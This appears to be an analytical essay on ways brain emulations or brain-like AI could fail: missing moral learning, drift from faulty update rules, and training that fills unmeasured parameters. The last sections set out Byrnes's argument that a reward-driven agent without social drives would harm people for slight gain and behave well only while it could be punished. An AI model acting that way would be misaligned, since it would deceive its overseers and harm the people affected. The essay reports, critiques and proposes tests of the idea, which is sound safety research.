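EVR had decades of ordinary social life before his tumour. Neurologists in Iowa studied two young adults who had suffered similar brain damage before the age of 16 months, one from a road accident and the other from surgery for a tumour. Both scored normally on tests of intellectual ability and grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well.

Both patients often lied, stole, and assaulted or otherwise abused people. Neither expressed guilt. In tests of moral reasoning they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. The same researchers had seen more than 25 patients whose brain damage had occurred in adulthood. Those patients generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and could still explain the social rules. The researchers suggested that the two patients injured early in life had never learned those rules, possibly because their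 injuries had disrupted the brain's control of reward and punishment.

A faulty copy of an adult would be more like EVR, since it would contain whatever the person had already learned about right and wrong. A brain-like AI with something missing from the start would be more like the two patients with early damage, whose histories suggest that good examples and patient teaching might not make up for what is missing.

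Two patients are a very small sample, though such cases are extremely rare. The patients were also not very formidable. Neither could keep a job or make realistic plans, and the researchers described their aggression as impulsive and their attempts to hide their misdeeds as almost childlike.

### Wrong update rules as a drug that never wears off

The 2026 memo on brain emulation predicts that if a team got the update rules slightly wrong, the copy would probably still make sense but would diverge from the original, much as a person does after taking a drug for a long time. People would still recognise the person, but their learning, emotions and personality would be altered. According to the memo, a copy might even turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

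The memo's evidence is that small chemical changes have large effects on living people. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of new ones. The memo also cites a variant of the gene for the enzyme COMT, which is supposed to affect how people think, although effects of single genes on thinking have often been small or hard to reproduce. By contrast, the memo describes the brain's fast electrical signalling as robust, because people cope well with losing brain tissue.

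Losing one piece of a brain is different from changing every synapse a little. General anaesthetics change fast signalling throughout the brain and make people unconscious within about a minute. A model therefore has to reproduce fast signalling more accurately than brain injuries suggest.

The drug comparison is also biased toward mild results. Doctors prescribe drugs that most patients tolerate, at doses chosen to leave them able to function, and nobody would choose a modelling error with such care. A drug also acts on a living brain that can partly adjust to it. Suppose a faulty rule makes a group of synapses 0.1% too strong each day and nothing corrects it. After a month they are 3% too strong, which might pass unnoticed. After a year the figure is

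1.001^365 ≈ 1.44

or 44% too strong. A copy running at five times human speed would get there in 73 days. Living brains have processes that pull their activity back toward normal, and a model without them could reach states that no living brain can. The memo mentions this possibility too, and it would more likely end in something like a seizure than in a changed personality.

Drift matters mainly because it can keep people from catching a fault in time. A copy could pass every test in its first week, then gradually become someone else after its owner had put it to work. The owner could restart it often from the original file, which would limit the drift but also erase everything it had learned. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay thinks people could instead link many models that each imitate a person for only a short time, which would give each model little time to drift.

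Researchers could test the memo's prediction on a small animal by running several emulations with slightly different update rules. The prediction would be wrong if most of the altered emulations soon fell silent or had seizures, because the errors would then disable the copy. It would also be wrong if they kept learning and behaving like the real animal for weeks. Nobody can run this test yet, because no existing emulation learns well enough to serve as the baseline.

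### Gaps filled by training

Benson-Tilsen discusses errors that a team makes on purpose by using training to set the numbers it can't measure. He imagines a near-copy that is just like a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges, because its learning method came from training and not from a brain. It would be more capable and less human than the unfinished model.

His reason is that training accepts anything that works, and a solution that works is easier to find than one that works the way a person does. He argues that training the model to imitate the person would help less than it seems to, because language models already imitate people fairly well without working like them inside.

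The evidence from flies and worms is mixed. Training made Lappalainen and colleagues' fly vision model more faithful, but it also let the digital sphinx walk using a worm's wiring.

The difference probably lies in how much the measurements leave for training to decide. The fly model had 734 free numbers, because all the neurons of one type shared the same settings. If a human brain had 3,000 types of neuron and each type needed 1,000 unmeasured numbers, training would have to set 3 million. If instead every neuron needed its own 1,000, the total would be

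8.6 × 10^10 × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10^13

Even if the team measured 99.9% of these values, training would still have to set the other 86 billion, about as many as in a sizeable language model. With that many values set by training, the program could learn a great deal that was never in the person's brain. Benson-Tilsen's worry is therefore much weaker if neurons of the same type are alike, including in how they learn.

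The training objective also matters. Training a model to match recordings of neurons would tend to make it more like the brain, which training it to do useful work would not. Without such recordings of a whole human brain, the team would have to rely on behaviour, tasks and data from other animals.

His argument is less informative about how capable the result would be. Training would improve a broken model, but nobody has shown that a patched brain model could outperform the original animal, let alone today's AI. The danger to other people also depends on whether the team calls the result a person. A team that believed it had copied a trustworthy woman might give the program her job without the testing an ordinary AI company would do on a patched model whose character it didn't know.

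A good test would be to use some tasks to fill the gaps in a model of a mouse's brain, then give the model different tasks. If it learned the new tasks over several weeks, as real mice do, made the same mistakes, and responded as they do to having particular neurons silenced, that would be strong evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view. A model that scored better than the mice but made different mistakes would support his view.

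### Learning without concern for others

The people who make the last kind of error in the table might not see it as an error. Under Byrnes's division of the brain, a team trying to build a machine that learns as well as a human could succeed by reproducing the ability to learn, even if it left out most of the drives that shape what a person wants.

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that scientists could plausibly reverse-engineer both subsystems within a decade or two, although it might take longer. But for the drives, he means only reverse-engineering them "well enough to enable brain-like AGI", a standard that a machine with curiosity and no compassion could meet.

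*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a situation its author fears. Researchers already have a powerful brain-like AI in the laboratory, with straightforward ways to make it far more powerful, and they ask him what reward function to give it. So far the AI pursues its reward, or something vaguely related to it, with "callous indifference to human welfare".

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes says the argument applies to a particular design, an agent that learns how the world works, predicts how much reward each plan will bring, and chooses accordingly. If nothing in the reward concerns people, such an agent would choose a plan that earns 101 points and ruins a town over one that earns 100 and harms nobody. It would still behave well whenever people could punish it, so its good behaviour in a laboratory would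 be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Human evidence supports part of this. Scheffer and colleagues cite studies of psychopathic offenders who showed empathy when researchers encouraged them to, but not spontaneously. Apparently, they were able to empathize but not inclined to. The cases of early brain injury suggest that even a good upbringing can fail to produce that inclination. But those patients' injuries were in the cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system, and their hypothalamus and brainstem were apparently unharmed. Their cases show that damage can prevent someone from learning concern for others, but they don't show what a healthy learner without social drives would become.

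Existing AI is the obvious counterexample. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached Byrnes after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable but was still friendly. Claude Code has no hypothalamus, and presumably learned this behavior from human writing and further training. A reader commenting on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* asked whether a machine could learn to invent things by imitating people, without becoming ruthless.

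Byrnes answers that brain-like AI would work differently from today's models. Those start by imitating people, and the interview describes the goal-seeking that later training adds as a "thin layer". An agent that learned mainly from reward would have much less human behaviour to fall back on. The distinction is fair, but it means his conclusion depends on companies choosing the more dangerous design. A company could train a brain-like learner on human writing and conduct as well as reward, and nobody knows how much concern for people it would pick up.

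Some findings would count directly against Byrnes. Researchers might discover that the brain's learning method works poorly without social drives, perhaps because a machine that takes no interest in people never learns language properly. They might also work out how the brain produces compassion before they understand how the cortex learns, although this looks unlikely at the present pace of that research. A more practical test would be to train agents from scratch on a simple reward, without human examples, and see whether they avoid harming others when harming them would increase the reward and nobody could punish the agents. If capable agents reliably avoided harm, Byrnes would be wrong about the design he fears most.
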